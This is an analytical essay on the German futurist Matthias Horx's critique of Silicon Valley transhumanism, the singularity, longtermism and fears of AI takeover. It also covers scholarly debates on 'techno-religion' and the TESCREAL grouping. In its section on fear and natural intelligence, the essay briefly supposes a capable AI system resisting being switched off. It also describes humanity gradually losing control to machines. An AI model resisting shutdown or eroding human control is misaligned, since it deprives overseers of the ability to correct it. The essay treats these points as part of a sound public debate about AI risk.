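# Matthias Horx's critique of Silicon Valley transhumanism and techno-solutionism

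## Who Matthias Horx is and which ideas he criticises

Matthias Horx (born 1955) is a German futurist, author and business speaker. For more than thirty years he has described social change to companies and general readers. He also criticises the futures associated with Silicon Valley, such as machines that surpass humans and human bodies merged with computers. In *The Strange Future* (2017), an essay for the magazine Monocle, he argued that the best known of these ideas are famous because people find them thrilling.

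One of those futures is a warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. If Horx is right about why such stories spread, the warning may deserve less belief than it gets. Whether that follows depends partly on what Horx is in a position to know and partly on which idea he is attacking at a given point, because several different ideas share the same label.

### From science fiction to the Zukunftsinstitut

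According to the *Curriculum Vitae Matthias Horx* on his website, Horx studied sociology in Frankfurt from 1973 to 1980, then drew comics and wrote science fiction until 1985. From 1980 to 1991 he was also an author and editor at the magazines Tempo and Merian and the weekly newspaper Die Zeit. His work in those years led to three books on the spirit of the 1980s.

In 1993 Horx and Peter Wippermann founded the Trendbüro, a marketing consultancy in Hamburg. Its clients included Philip Morris, Unilever and Beiersdorf, according to London Speaker Bureau's agency profile, *Matthias Horx*. Müller (2003), in *Alles wird gut* ("All Will Be Well"), a hostile portrait for the weekly Jungle World, explains this turn to consumption as a revolt against critical theory, the left-wing school of thought that distrusted consumer culture. Horx saw what people buy, and how they use brands to show where they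 belong, as good evidence of their values.

Horx made his name with the Zukunftsinstitut ("Future Institute"). The agency profile dates its founding to 1996, but 1998 is the better date. Another profile from the London Speaker Bureau places the founding five years after that of the Trendbüro, which makes it 1998. Horx's own CV also gives 1998, as does a Zukunftsinstitut staff page, which lists a managing director in post since the founding "im Jahre 1998". The earlier date is probably that of his departure from the Trendbüro, which Müller places in 1996.

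In 2023 Horx and other researchers founded a think tank in Frankfurt called The Future:Project. He told the trade paper Österreichische Textilzeitung (2024) that they did so because futurists had concentrated on megatrends, the big, slow shifts such as globalisation, and these were now in crisis. Extending a trend in a straight line, he said, always leads to errors of thinking eventually. This was a notable concession, because his previous company had listed megatrend analysis among its core skills.

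Horx has published more than twenty books. *Matthias Horx*, a page by the speakers' agency Perspektiven, lists one on AI, *Das KI-Manifest* (2024), whose subtitle refers to 37 slogans, theses and commandments. *AI manifesto* (2026), a page by the German civil liberties group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst, recommends it as a "profoundly human critique of AI".

Horx was not always so sceptical. Müller quotes an early Horx book in which "extropian" technology suspends the law that all matter decays, followed by "transhumanism", a symbiosis of human and machine. In the same book, Horx forecasts that within a thousand years people will settle wars by creating black holes. Müller picked these passages to make Horx look silly, so they are weak evidence of what Horx firmly believed. But they do show that he once made the kind of long-range technological forecasts he now derides.

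### What a trend researcher sells

Trend research is a branch of consulting. Pfadenhauer (2004), in *Wie forschen Trendforscher* ("How Do Trend Researchers Do Research"), places it between market research and futures research. Trend researchers try to spot social and cultural changes early, name them and judge what they mean for a client's business. Pfadenhauer found that the trade in the German-speaking countries was based only outside universities. It earned money from several products, including books, lectures, market studies and brand advice.

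In TÜV Nord's interview *Matthias Horx* (2017), Horx said that the Zukunftsinstitut observed society and the economy, ran experiments, wrote studies and used the findings to help companies through change. An offshoot called futureworks sold "WorkBoxes", kits that let clients run the institute's workshops on their own premises.

The institute's short introduction to the field, *Trendforschung* (2010), concedes that social change is mostly gradual but customers want something new, so agencies "invent" more and more trends, which become ever more marginal. It describes the gifted trend researcher as a "mental seismograph" who works with feeling and instinct, and also insists that serious trend research rests on figures tracked over time, but it does not explain how the two fit together.

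A companion text, *Die Unterschiede zwischen Trend- und Zukunftsforschung* (2010), distinguishes trend research from futures research. As the institute defines them, trend research diagnoses changes already under way and looks five to ten years ahead, while futures research projects those changes over longer periods, up to several hundred years. The institute claimed competence in both.

Academic futures researchers have mostly distanced themselves from trend research. *Zukunftsforschung*, a paper from the Berlin research institute IZT, lists it among the "pseudo-scientific" activities from which the discipline has to set itself apart. The paper also uses shorter time horizons, treating 20 to 50 years as the long term and anything beyond that as an exception. The discipline studies possible, probable and desirable futures, on the assumption that nobody can fully determine which one will come.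 According to Pfadenhauer, its usual tools are scenarios, simulations and Delphi surveys, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. The Freie Universität Berlin has taught a master's degree in the subject since 2010 and points students to a peer-reviewed journal.

The sociologist Holger Rust made the fullest case against trend researchers. Pfadenhauer sets out three of his complaints, which are that their prophecies are trivial, that they take pieces of science without regard to where they came from, and that they do not disclose their methods. Horx calls his method "scanning", but a reader of his trend books cannot find out who scanned what, or how. Pfadenhauer partially defends the trade, replying that Rust judged it by its bestsellers and newspaper columns, which are largely advertising, and that the consulting work behind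 them might look different. Horx also denied that trend research was about prediction at all, and preferred to call it a kind of ethnology of the present.

A drawback of that reply is that, if the published books are advertising, readers who have only the books cannot check the claims in them. This matters here because Horx criticises Silicon Valley in books, columns and lectures.

AI researchers build systems, measure what those systems can do or try to work out why they behave as they do. Horx's CV includes none of this work. He has made a living from the way stories about the future circulate and sell, so he speaks about that from experience. But his career gives him no more authority than any other well-read observer on what a particular machine will be able to do in five years.

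### Humanistic futurism

Horx calls his alternative "humanistic futurism" and lists its principles on his website under the title *Humanistic Futurism*. It starts from "man, his whole being" and treats technology as important but not decisive. Horx argues that how people cooperate, feel and think shapes the future at least as much as inventions do, and that people can also steer it deliberately. Another principle is that futurists should examine the expectations they bring to the subject and ask where those are wrong and why.

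On a companion page, *The Magic of the Future*, Horx criticises what he calls "future bullshit", over-excited propaganda about tomorrow. His examples are a refrigerator that communicates with the coffee machine, sensors planted in our brains, AI that takes over our jobs and robots that care for the elderly. He also argues that much of what passes for a trend helps somebody sell something, as the wellness trend does for sauna manufacturers.

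On his lecture page, *Themes*, Horx argues that futurologists have so far explained the future through technological and economic constraints and should now explain it through human change. *Kurzbiografie Matthias Horx*, a biography for the German central bank, puts this idea most strongly, saying that tomorrow arises first in a change of consciousness and only then unfolds in the world. In a 2024 interview with the Augsburger Allgemeine, *Wir schießen gerne mit den alten Kanonen auf neue Phänomene*, Horx said that his kind of futures research is less and less about forecasts tied to dates and more about understanding "spaces of possibility".

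Horx is right that the effects of a technology depend heavily on what people do with it, and that a forecast covering only the hardware leaves out half the process. But humanistic futurism is thin as a method. Its principles give a futurist no way to choose between two rival forecasts, or to know what observation would show that a forecast was wrong. The first principle is to be "sceptical of technical or apocalyptic exaggerations". Everybody is against exaggeration, but it is hard to find out whether a given claim is exaggerated, and Horx needs evidence about the claim itself to do so.

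Horx's suspicion of sales talk also applies to him. Müller wrote that bad news was the one thing Horx's business audiences did not want, and that Horx duly told them everything would be fine. His current lectures offer "confidence in times of disruptive change". Showing that someone profits from a story does not settle whether it is true, and this holds for Horx as much as for an engineer with a stake in an AI company.

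### Six ideas under one label

Silicon Valley's ideas are linked but involve different kinds of claim, though critics often treat them as a single creed. In *Wie die Techno-Religion unsere Welt verzaubert* ("How the Techno-Religion Enchants Our World"), Latzer (2026) describes a transhumanist "techno-religion" and accuses politicians of using digital solutionism to present every problem as technically solvable. He finds the link between transhumanism and longtermism especially worrying.

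**Transhumanism** is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, *Transhumanism*, although the ideas are older. An interview published by the German arts organisation Werkleitz, *kern des transhumanismus*, traces many of them to the scientist J. D. Bernal in the late 1920s. People still use the word inconsistently. Prohl notes in *Oliver Krüger*, a review of Krüger's book on the movement, that some people use "transhumanism" and "posthumanism" for a philosophy that calls for abolishing humanity as a curse on the planet. That is close to the opposite of what Huxley wanted. As used here, transhumanism is a claim about what people should do, and a person can hold it without believing that any of it will happen soon.

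**Superintelligence** means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The standard text is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The definition doesn't specify when or how quickly a machine might reach that level.

The **singularity** is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the case in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In this argument, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and so on. Whether this leads to an explosion in ability depends on how much each gain helps with the next. Suppose that ability *I* grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*p*, where *k* is a positive constant. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential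 and never reaches infinity. If *p* is above 1, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. If *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. No real machine becomes infinitely clever, but this toy model illustrates the dispute over how fast ability would grow. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive gradually over fifty years agrees that machines will reach that level but rejects the explosion.

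**Existential risk from AI** is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* supplied the general concept, which also covers nuclear war and engineered diseases. Showing that the catastrophe is unlikely does not refute this claim about probability, because even a one per cent chance would be alarming.

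**Longtermism** is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill defends it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) from three premises: future people count morally, there could be a vast number of them, and actions today can change how their lives go. It is a position in ethics and contains no forecast about machines. Concern about AI does not depend on longtermism, because a one per cent chance of extinction in the near future amounts to an expected 80 million deaths among the roughly eight billion people already alive.

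**Techno-solutionism** is the habit of treating social and political problems as technical ones that the right invention will solve. The writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the charge in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), and hardly anyone applies the label to themselves.

The movement that hoped for superhuman machines also produced some of the earliest systematic worry about them. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, a few years before writing his paper on existential risks. But a person can easily hold one of these views without the other. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in the magazine Wired in 2000, that intelligent robots, along with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, might destroy humanity. He also doubted that a person who moved their mind into a machine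 would still be human, and he urged researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had prompted the essay, wants people to merge with their machines and expects this, on balance, to go well.

An argument against one of these ideas therefore might not apply to the others. For example, proving that no one will ever upload a mind would not show that people can keep control of a very capable AI system.

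Horx's own position does not match the bundle either. The Österreichische Textilzeitung printed the contents of *15 Gegentrends* ("15 Counter-Trends"), a book he wrote with three co-authors at The Future:Project. The ninth counter-trend is "Longtermismus", set against a "racing present". The phrase suggests patience and long-range thinking in general more than MacAskill's philosophy, and Horx told the paper that counter-trends are there to complete the picture, so listing one is not an endorsement. Still, the entry is surprising from someone who might be expected to reject everything Silicon Valley believes about the future.

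## What Horx says in his essays, books and interviews

Horx makes his most complete argument about popular visions of the future in a 2017 essay for Monocle. His books and interviews add arguments about fear, human intelligence, technical fixes and how societies react against technology. These don't all support the same conclusion, and a few are closer to the worries about AI than to the case against them.

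### "The Strange Future"

Horx begins the Monocle essay by observing how little the popular picture of the future changes. In the 1960s and 1970s people expected flying cars, rockets and funny home robots, and much of that picture remains. He writes that three "futurisms" have circulated since about 2000. Doomsayers follow the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report warned that economic growth would hit the planet's limits. "Motivation Mavericks" loudly promote connected lifestyles, and technological utopians such as the physicist Michio Kaku promise a future full of marvellous machines.

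Horx treats the warning that AI will take over as part of the standard talk about technology. He argues that technological futurism turned simple linear models into sensations that people find both exciting and frightening. On this account, utopians and alarmists draw on the same material.

Horx says these forecasts persist because nobody can falsify a long-term technology forecast. If the machine fails to appear, the forecaster says it will come later. Horx calls this the "runaway" narrative.

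This complaint is fair against forecasts with no date. It works less well against dated ones, since somebody who promised a machine by 2010 was wrong in 2011, whatever they said next. Sometimes the technology does arrive later. The American telephone company AT&T launched a video telephone service in 1964 that hardly anyone wanted, and video calls are now routine. *Das Technolution-Modell* (2010), a paper on forecasting technology from Horx's own company, Horx Zukunftsinstitut, had conceded years earlier that forecasters got some technologies right but in many cases had the timing or the path wrong.

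The runaway narrative also describes warnings poorly. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster in the next decade thinks there will probably be none, so a decade without disaster is only slight evidence against their view.

Horx then lists the predictions he says appear in every talk or magazine supplement about the future: chips under our skin, robots everywhere, houses that run themselves, AI coming "over" us, cyberspace and self-driving cars. He presents the list as evidence of conformity and does not examine the items on it. Yet in the same year he told TÜV Nord that his Tesla proved "that computers really can learn to drive", so he apparently thought at least one of these clichés was coming true.

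Horx attributes the conformity to futurists working in an entertainment business. They become famous if people remember what they said, which depends on how loud and thrilling the story is. People know Ray Kurzweil, he writes, because the singularity is a "fascinating mad (and sad), idea", not because it is on its way. In Pfister's *Alles wird sich neu formen* (2025) ("Everything Will Take a New Shape"), an interview for the magazine Schweizer Illustrierte, Horx said that a test predicts with 90 per cent certainty whether a couple will still be together in five years, but nobody is interested. He said people don't want to know about futures that disappoint them or force them to change.

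In the sentence about Kurzweil, Horx explains why the singularity is famous and makes clear that he doesn't expect it. But he gives no argument about machines, and the idea could be both thrilling and true.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows the limits of the argument from fame. Suppose a reader gives a forecast a 5 per cent chance of coming true and then learns that it is famous. To get the new odds, the reader multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the chance that a true forecast becomes famous to the chance that a false one does. If a forecast's fame depends only on how thrilling it is, this ratio is 1, and the reader should stay at 5 per cent because fame is not evidence either way.

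Horx can only lower the figure if false forecasts become famous more easily than true ones. He hints that they do when he writes that nobody knows the psychologist Philip Tetlock's careful "superforecasters". But even if false forecasts were twice as likely to become famous, the figure would only fall to about 2.6 per cent, which is still very large for a forecast of extinction.

According to the German technology site BASIC thinking (2017), Horx also told young entrepreneurs at a lecture in Berlin that the more experts know about a field, the more often their predictions are wrong. If he is right, engineers' predictions about AI deserve little trust, whether they are reassuring or alarming.

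The German version of the essay, *Die seltsame Zukunft*, which the magazine baff printed in 2022, is a poor substitute for the English one. It leaves out the three futurisms and the sentence about Kurzweil, so it contains no verdict on the singularity. Its statement that AI will "übernehmen" us (take us over) is clearer than the English "come 'over' us", but baff gives the English essay as its source, so the clearer wording may be a translator's.

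### Fear and natural intelligence

Horx published his advice as a popular guide, *15 1/2 Regeln für die Zukunft* ("15½ Rules for the Future"), in 2019. Each chapter title is a rule. The first is to beware of "future bullshit", the fourth is to trust natural intelligence instead of fearing artificial intelligence, and the seventh is not to mistake yourself for your fear. The chapter on AI is among the longest in the book, at about thirty pages.

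In interviews, Horx uses "future bullshit" mostly to mean gadgets that nobody needs. He told Pfister about a phase in which everyone said the bathroom had to be remote-controlled, with a mirror that would comment on its owner's looks each morning and recommend vitamins. *The post-digital age has already begun* (Wassermann, 2019), a trade report on one of Horx's annual trend studies, describes smart homes that turn residents into "their own electronic caretakers". These complaints about consumer electronics are sensible, but they have no bearing on whether a very capable AI system would be safe.

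Horx also applies this point about fear more widely. In *Zukunft braucht Mut* ("The Future Needs Courage"), a 2016 interview with the magazine KOMPASS about anxiety over the future, he said that such fears have little to do with reality. He said they come from misinformation and our own state of mind, and that "we project our inner fears onto the world". The magazine's examples were scarce resources, terrorism, an ageing population and climate change, not AI.

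Seven years later he said almost the opposite. In *Folge 62 Aus Regierungskreisen* (2023), an episode about AI from the German government's podcast, the host brought up "German Angst", the national reputation for timidity. Horx said he would be careful with that accusation. People can exaggerate fear until they freeze, he said, but fear is also an instinctive signal that something isn't quite right. The later view is better, because some fears are projections and others are accurate, and you can't tell from a person's state of mind which kind they have.

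Horx explains what he means by natural intelligence most clearly in the TÜV Nord interview. He dismissed much of the talk about AI as "pure hype" and said that participants in the debate confuse intelligence, which he defined as the ability to operate logically, with consciousness. He said that people need feelings, instinct, intuition and soul, and that these exist only in "carbon-based bodies".

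He gave no reason why carbon should matter. If he is right, though, a mind copied into a computer would lose everything that made it a person, which is a serious objection to one transhumanist hope. His claim is a much weaker argument against fear of AI, because a system needs no feelings to find a flaw in a bank's software or to resist being switched off. It only needs to be good at reaching its goal. Horx's distinction between intelligence and consciousness even supports that fear, since it allows a machine to be highly capable while caring about nothing.

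By January 2025 Horx was making a more practical argument. He told Pfister that AI would not replace people in emotional and complex matters, and that the euphoria about it was "extremely" driven by economics. He said sellers tell companies that AI will let them employ fewer people, but correcting and weighing its output usually takes more effort than leaving the job to a practised team. Somebody could at least check this last claim by measuring hours and costs, but Horx offered no figures for it.

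### Adapting to the machine

Rule 5 of the book is to grasp the "true co-evolution" of technology and people. Horx had already written about the evolution of technology in *Technolution* (2007). His lecture *The co-evolution between technology and humankind*, according to an undated description, addresses why we do not live on the moon or fly in cars, and why so many sensational promises end as flops or niche products.

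Horx told TÜV Nord that every technology has a pioneering phase and is then "forced to fit into human dimensions". He gave Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, as an example of hype that flopped. A forecaster who looks only at what engineers can build will miss this second stage. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts about products that people must choose to buy and use every day, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts about AI that companies or armies adopt because their rivals have it, whether or not anyone enjoys living with it.

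In the Bundesregierung podcast, Horx also described people adapting to machines, which he calls the matrix effect. They build their surroundings for machines or make themselves more like machines. For cars to drive themselves safely at high speed on a motorway, he said, the whole road must be rebuilt so that the cars can read it, down to the lane markings at roadworks. He found this "reverse adaptation" very questionable and saw the same danger in schools that digitise lessons and then test them automatically.

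This is one of his more interesting ideas, but it doesn't fit his advice to stop fearing AI. If people keep rearranging their roads, schools and offices to suit machines, they may eventually be unable to run them without machines. Horx doesn't go that far, but humans could permanently lose control this way, through many small, convenient steps, even if no robot ever rebels.

Wassermann quotes Horx on the motive: "Something in us seems to long for self-abandonment", a wish to hand everything complex and human over to machines. Horx recommends digital realism over both "digital fatalism" and "digital fanaticism", and he insists that people cannot outsource decisions that rest on values and priorities. This is doubtful if he means that machines are unable to make such decisions, because a bank can let a program decide who gets a loan. He may instead mean that people should not hand them over,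 and many of those who worry about AI would agree with that.

### Countertrends and cooperation

Horx aims his criticism of technical fixes at a loosely defined group. On the government podcast he spoke of "Dataisten", or data fetishists, who believe, for example, that robots can replace human care. He also described companies in a deep crisis of purpose that bring in a lot of computer equipment and expect it to solve their problem. He said the problem usually lies in the company's culture or goals. Horx has advised companies long enough to have seen this everyday form of techno-solutionism. He included himself in the criticism, saying he had been a "very one-dimensional" advocate of digital strategies for many years.

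Horx offers two ideas in place of the fix. The first is that every trend produces a countertrend. He told the Augsburger Allgemeine in December 2024 that people believed ten or twenty years ago that printed books would soon disappear, but publishers still print almost as many. In his view, constant screen use eventually drives people to madness or exhaustion, so they return to paper. He saw the same reaction in Scandinavian moves to ban smartphones for under-15s. He calls this reaction to one-sided developments a "dialectic of the world" that we can trust.

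He had been saying so for about a decade. Druckmarkt's *Die digitale Entgiftung* (2015) ("The Digital Detox") reports his belief that the digital revolution had reached its peak and that a movement of "media asceticism" was forming against it. In 2019 he cited vinyl records and paper notebooks as evidence. Druckmarkt is a magazine for the printing trade, and Wassermann's report appeared on the news site of Muller Martini, a maker of bookbinding machines. In both cases Horx was telling people in the print business that print had a future, which by his own standards is a reason to be a little suspicious of the claim.

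The countertrend argument has the same defect that Horx finds in technology forecasts. It gives no date or size, so nothing can refute it. If a countertrend hasn't appeared, he can say it will come later. In the 2017 lecture he offered comfort about the dominance of Google, Facebook and Amazon by saying that every monopoly in history has fallen "sooner or later". In the Augsburger Allgemeine he defended a failed forecast about Facebook by saying that it had come true, only much later. A countertrend can also be real but small, as with vinyl, which came back although most people still stream their music.

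The other idea is that growth should come from better cooperation. Horx told the newspaper that consuming and working more will no longer produce growth. He said it arises when people cooperate better, companies become more humane places to work and societies resolve their conflicts. He pointed to the United States, where the economy was growing by more than three per cent while many people felt poorer, more aggrieved and more divided.

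The American example shows that growth doesn't make people content. It doesn't show that cooperation produces growth, a claim for which Horx offered no evidence. He objects mainly to machines that stand in for human contact, not to technology in general. His list of new sources of growth includes hydrogen, and in several interviews he praises AI that works in the background, helping to develop cancer drugs or coordinating the power from millions of solar panels.

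### The dangers he sees and the subjects he leaves out

In the Augsburger Allgemeine interview, Horx said that the internet and AI are changing how we communicate with ourselves and the world "in a dangerous way". He called this the third media crisis in human history, after the invention of writing and the arrival of the printing press. He said the press had "horrific" side effects at first, spreading the *Hexenhammer*, a witch-hunting manual, and feeding the fanaticism of the religious wars.

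He meant the comparison partly as comfort, since societies did learn to live with print. But that learning took about two hundred years, from Gutenberg's press around 1450 to the end of Europe's great religious wars in 1648, and involved an enormous number of deaths. A countertrend also needs people who are still able to react, so it can correct harms that society survives, such as addictive phones or witch-hunting manuals, but not extinction or a permanent loss of control.

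On the government podcast he named more ordinary dangers. He called the new chatbots a "stochastic parrot", a common term for a program that strings words together by statistical pattern without understanding them. He said they threatened creative jobs, including his own, and would tempt pupils to let a machine do their homework. He also said that in the first big wave of digitalisation "we" had rather neglected the question of what a humane future would be, and that society had never properly dealt with the hatred and constant agitation that came with the internet. He wanted politicians to start questioning themselves earlier this time. But he expected people to resist if companies put AI into everything, and said this would "regulate itself".

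All of these dangers concern work, school and public debate. Horx has made no known statement on human extinction through AI or on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He has also made none on longtermism as a philosophy, although he calls one of his counter-trends "Longtermismus", or on three men whom critics often link with these ideas: Elon Musk of Tesla, the investor Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. His only known comments on transhumanism are the enthusiastic lines in his early book. Of the six ideas that critics group together, he has given a clear verdict by name only on the singularity, in a single sentence.

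Horx may have taken a definite position on warnings of extinction elsewhere. DIGITAL X's *The Future Projects*, a speaker page for a 2025 technology event, mentions a regular "Future Column", and Horx makes a monthly podcast with his wife and his son Tristan, *Zukunftsfragen* ("Questions of the Future"), which covers technological upheaval among other subjects. His 2024 book *Das KI-Manifest* is another likely place to look. Unless one of these contains such a position, anyone who quotes Horx against these warnings is applying his account of fame to a question on which he has no known position.

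## Whether Silicon Valley's futurism is a religion or an ideology

Critics often call Silicon Valley's hopes for the future a substitute religion, but Horx's known texts only partly support counting him among them. On 21 June 2017 he told TÜV Nord that people were spreading "horror stories that at some point become just as irrefutable as religious myths". He was answering a question about the future of AI, so the comparison applies to frightening stories about machines. He does not liken transhumanism itself to a religion, a promise of salvation or an ideology in any known text.

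The comparison is also narrow, because Horx likened the stories to myths only in that nobody can refute them. But in the same answer he dismissed much of the talk about AI as hype. If no evidence could refute the stories, he needs some other reason for thinking them false.

Six years later, on the Bundesregierung podcast, Horx called AI "a mythological term" and described a myth inside the computer, the promise of total comfort. He said that when you tell children about a machine that does their homework, plays with them and takes out the rubbish, they want one, but then a clever girl asks whether she will still be allowed to draw. This is the closest he comes to describing a technological paradise. But he also said that the idea of digitalising everything is often just a recipe for cutting costs, an economic motive that requires no faith.

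Horx also uses apocalyptic language loosely. He told the Augsburger Allgemeine that a weak economy sets off "Weltuntergangsgeschrei", or screaming about the end of the world. Journalists have used religious language just as loosely about him. In *The Guru of the Future*, an announcement for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Kopplin (2009) calls Horx "a modern-day prophet". Applied to an optimistic trend researcher, the word is little evidence of what anyone believes. Scholars of religion and media have compared Silicon Valley's futurism to religion more carefully.

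### Immortality, omniscience and a church

In *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* ("Virtuality and Immortality"), the scholar of religion Oliver Krüger (2019) traces transhumanist ideas through cybernetics and theories of evolution to the eighteenth-century picture of man as a machine. He draws his evidence from texts and the people who wrote them. One forerunner he discusses is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that human thought would merge into a planet-wide "noosphere" and that the universe was heading for a divine "Omega point".

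Krüger finds that religious and secular ideas of progress now mix more than they used to. He writes that Kurzweil's followers proclaim a "Naherwartung" of superintelligence, the word theologians use for the early Christians' belief that Christ would return very soon. Some links to religion are explicit. Krüger's list of leading figures includes a co-founder of the Church of Perpetual Life, established in 2013, which promotes cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later.

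Krüger also supplies better evidence for Horx's account of fame than Horx does. At a transhumanist congress in London in 2000, nobody Krüger talked to had heard of Kurzweil. Krüger thought Kurzweil's writings less original than those of the roboticist Hans Moravec or the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, and later suspected that the whole movement would be a short-lived fashion. But Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and the Singularity University, which he co-founded, revived the debate, put him at its centre and made the idea famous, although by Krüger's account little in it was new.

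To some extent, people also reached the same ideas without drawing on any religious tradition. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, made the case for self-improving machines on purely technical grounds that don't depend on Teilhard's ideas. Krüger's history therefore explains the movement's imagery and its longing for immortality better than it explains the case for an intelligence explosion.

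Krüger also objects to that case. He notes that while Kurzweil's followers were announcing superintelligence, life expectancy in the United States was falling for the third year in a row because of the drug crisis. He concludes that progress is not a mathematical quantity and depends on how a society develops. This is a good reply to anyone who expects better computers to make life better automatically. But chips can improve while life expectancy falls, so the objection is weak against a prediction about computers alone.

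Michael Latzer, a media scholar at the University of Zurich, describes a "techno-religion". He calls it an implicit religion, meaning one that has no organisation and whose followers often don't know that they belong to it. He argues that people now seek in technology the powers they once reserved for gods: omniscience in generative AI, omnipresence in settling space, omnipotence in artificial life and immortality in uploading the mind.

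Latzer also cites a survey from Switzerland. Almost half the population believes in a future superintelligence, and most of those believers expect it within five years. Just under a quarter suspect a higher power behind the suggestions they get from digital services. A quarter use such services in a ritualised way, and 15 per cent say they find spiritual peace through them. Younger people score higher on all these measures.

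The first of these figures, the share who expect superintelligence, is weak evidence of religion. That expectation can be an ordinary forecast, like one about fusion power, so counting it as a sign of faith assumes what Latzer needs to show. The belief in a higher power is much stranger, and no engineering argument would lead anyone to it. But Latzer reports each share separately. To show that these answers belong to one religion, he would need to show that the same people tend to give all of them. If people who expect superintelligence were no more likely than others to find peace in their apps, "techno-religion" would be a name for several unrelated attitudes. Latzer also expects followers to be unaware of their faith, so they can't refute him by denying it. This makes his thesis hard to test in much the way that Horx complains about.

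Latzer's most practical worry is that people hand their judgement to algorithms, often out of convenience, and gradually lose the ability to set their own standards. He includes weapons that kill autonomously among the systems people trust in this way. Horx has a similar worry about people who hand complex human decisions to machines. Both could be right about this whether or not Silicon Valley's futurism is a religion.

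Other scholars disagree about whether to call AI a religion. According to the University of Lucerne's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026), the ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger rejects the label because AI lacks essential elements of a religion, above all the possibility of a personal relationship with the divine. His test seems too strict, since it would also exclude some forms of Buddhism. Prohl (2026) argues in *AI and Religion* that AI has long since become a religion, because people discuss it and engage with it in ways typical of religions. She cites, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI, who described AI as a "magical intelligence in the sky". Altman sells AI, though, so the phrase may reflect marketing more than faith.

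This dispute is about the meaning of "religion", and settling it would not show what machines will be able to do. It may help explain why the ideas spread so easily. Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, an interview with Beth Singler, a scholar of digital religion, opens by observing that ideas about transcendence and the end of the world are much older than computers. People use these ideas to make sense of AI. Someone who knows the story of the last judgement can follow a story about superintelligence without knowing anything about software.

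### The TESCREAL grouping and its critics

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former research assistant to Kurzweil, calls longtermism an ideology. That word suits Torres's argument better than "religion" because the argument is mainly about money, power and priorities. In an interview with Menhard, *An odd and peculiar ideology*, Torres argues that longtermism drives much of the research at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and cites Elon Musk's remark that it is a "close match for my philosophy".

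Torres objects mainly to longtermist arithmetic. Some longtermists follow Nick Bostrom in imagining that the universe could hold 10^58 digital people living in computer simulations. An action that helped only 0.0001 per cent of them would reach 10^52 people. About 1.3 billion people live in poverty today, so on this reckoning helping people in the distant future matters more than helping the poor now, even if the chance of success is tiny. Torres fears that people who think this way will treat climate change as trivial as long as it doesn't threaten extinction. Torres also fears that somebody who sees utopia within reach will feel entitled to kill for it, as members of earlier utopian movements did.

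The first fear follows fairly directly from the numbers if a longtermist accepts them and counts possible people as heavily as living ones. Evidence that longtermists kept spending heavily on today's poor would count against it. The second fear is based on an analogy with past movements, and Torres gives Menhard no example of a longtermist who has acted this way. Torres warns only that this could happen, without giving a date or a probability, so the claim is as hard to refute as the forecasts Horx mocks.

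Torres and Horx also share an idea unrelated to religion. Torres uses the political theorist Langdon Winner's term "reverse adaptation" for the habit of judging people by machine standards, such as speed and reliability. Horx used almost the same phrase on the government podcast to describe rebuilding roads and schools to suit machines.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru widened the argument in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism (an early, libertarian-leaning form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want to spread intelligent life through the universe, rationalists here are members of an online movement devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources. Torres and Gebru argue that these movements share members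 and values and descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that their shared outlook motivates much of the race to build artificial general intelligence.

Some of the descent is easy to document. Krüger lists Julian Huxley, who popularised the word transhumanism, as a eugenicist, and Bostrom appears in the histories of both transhumanism and longtermism. But a shared ancestor doesn't show that people hold the same views today, and longtermists object that the grouping joins people who disagree. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, stayed in the same circles but reversed his advice. In 2000 he published *Singularitarian Principles*, which favoured bringing about the singularity. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone and that governments should stop anyone from building it.

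The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) also fits the grouping awkwardly. In *The penalty of Adams*, he defends transhumanism and the study of existential risks against *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book by the science journalist Adam Becker, which he calls a "strongly ideologically charged pamphlet". But he calls the fear that AI will exterminate humanity "unsupported nonsense" and a dangerous case of crying wolf. Torres and Gebru could reply that Christians have fought wars over doctrine and still share a religion. That is fair, but then readers can use the label only to trace where a set of ideas came from, not to infer what a particular member of the group thinks about AI risk or whether the member is right.

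Ćirković's main reply to Becker is that no future, whatever a person's politics, is possible unless humanity manages the risks of extinction. This is true, but it doesn't show that AI is one of those risks. Becker can want humanity to survive and still think that warnings about superintelligence are a distraction. Ćirković also says that Becker's hostility comes from left-wing academia, which is the same kind of argument that critics make about transhumanists. Even if he is right about where the hostility comes from, Becker's objections could still be correct.

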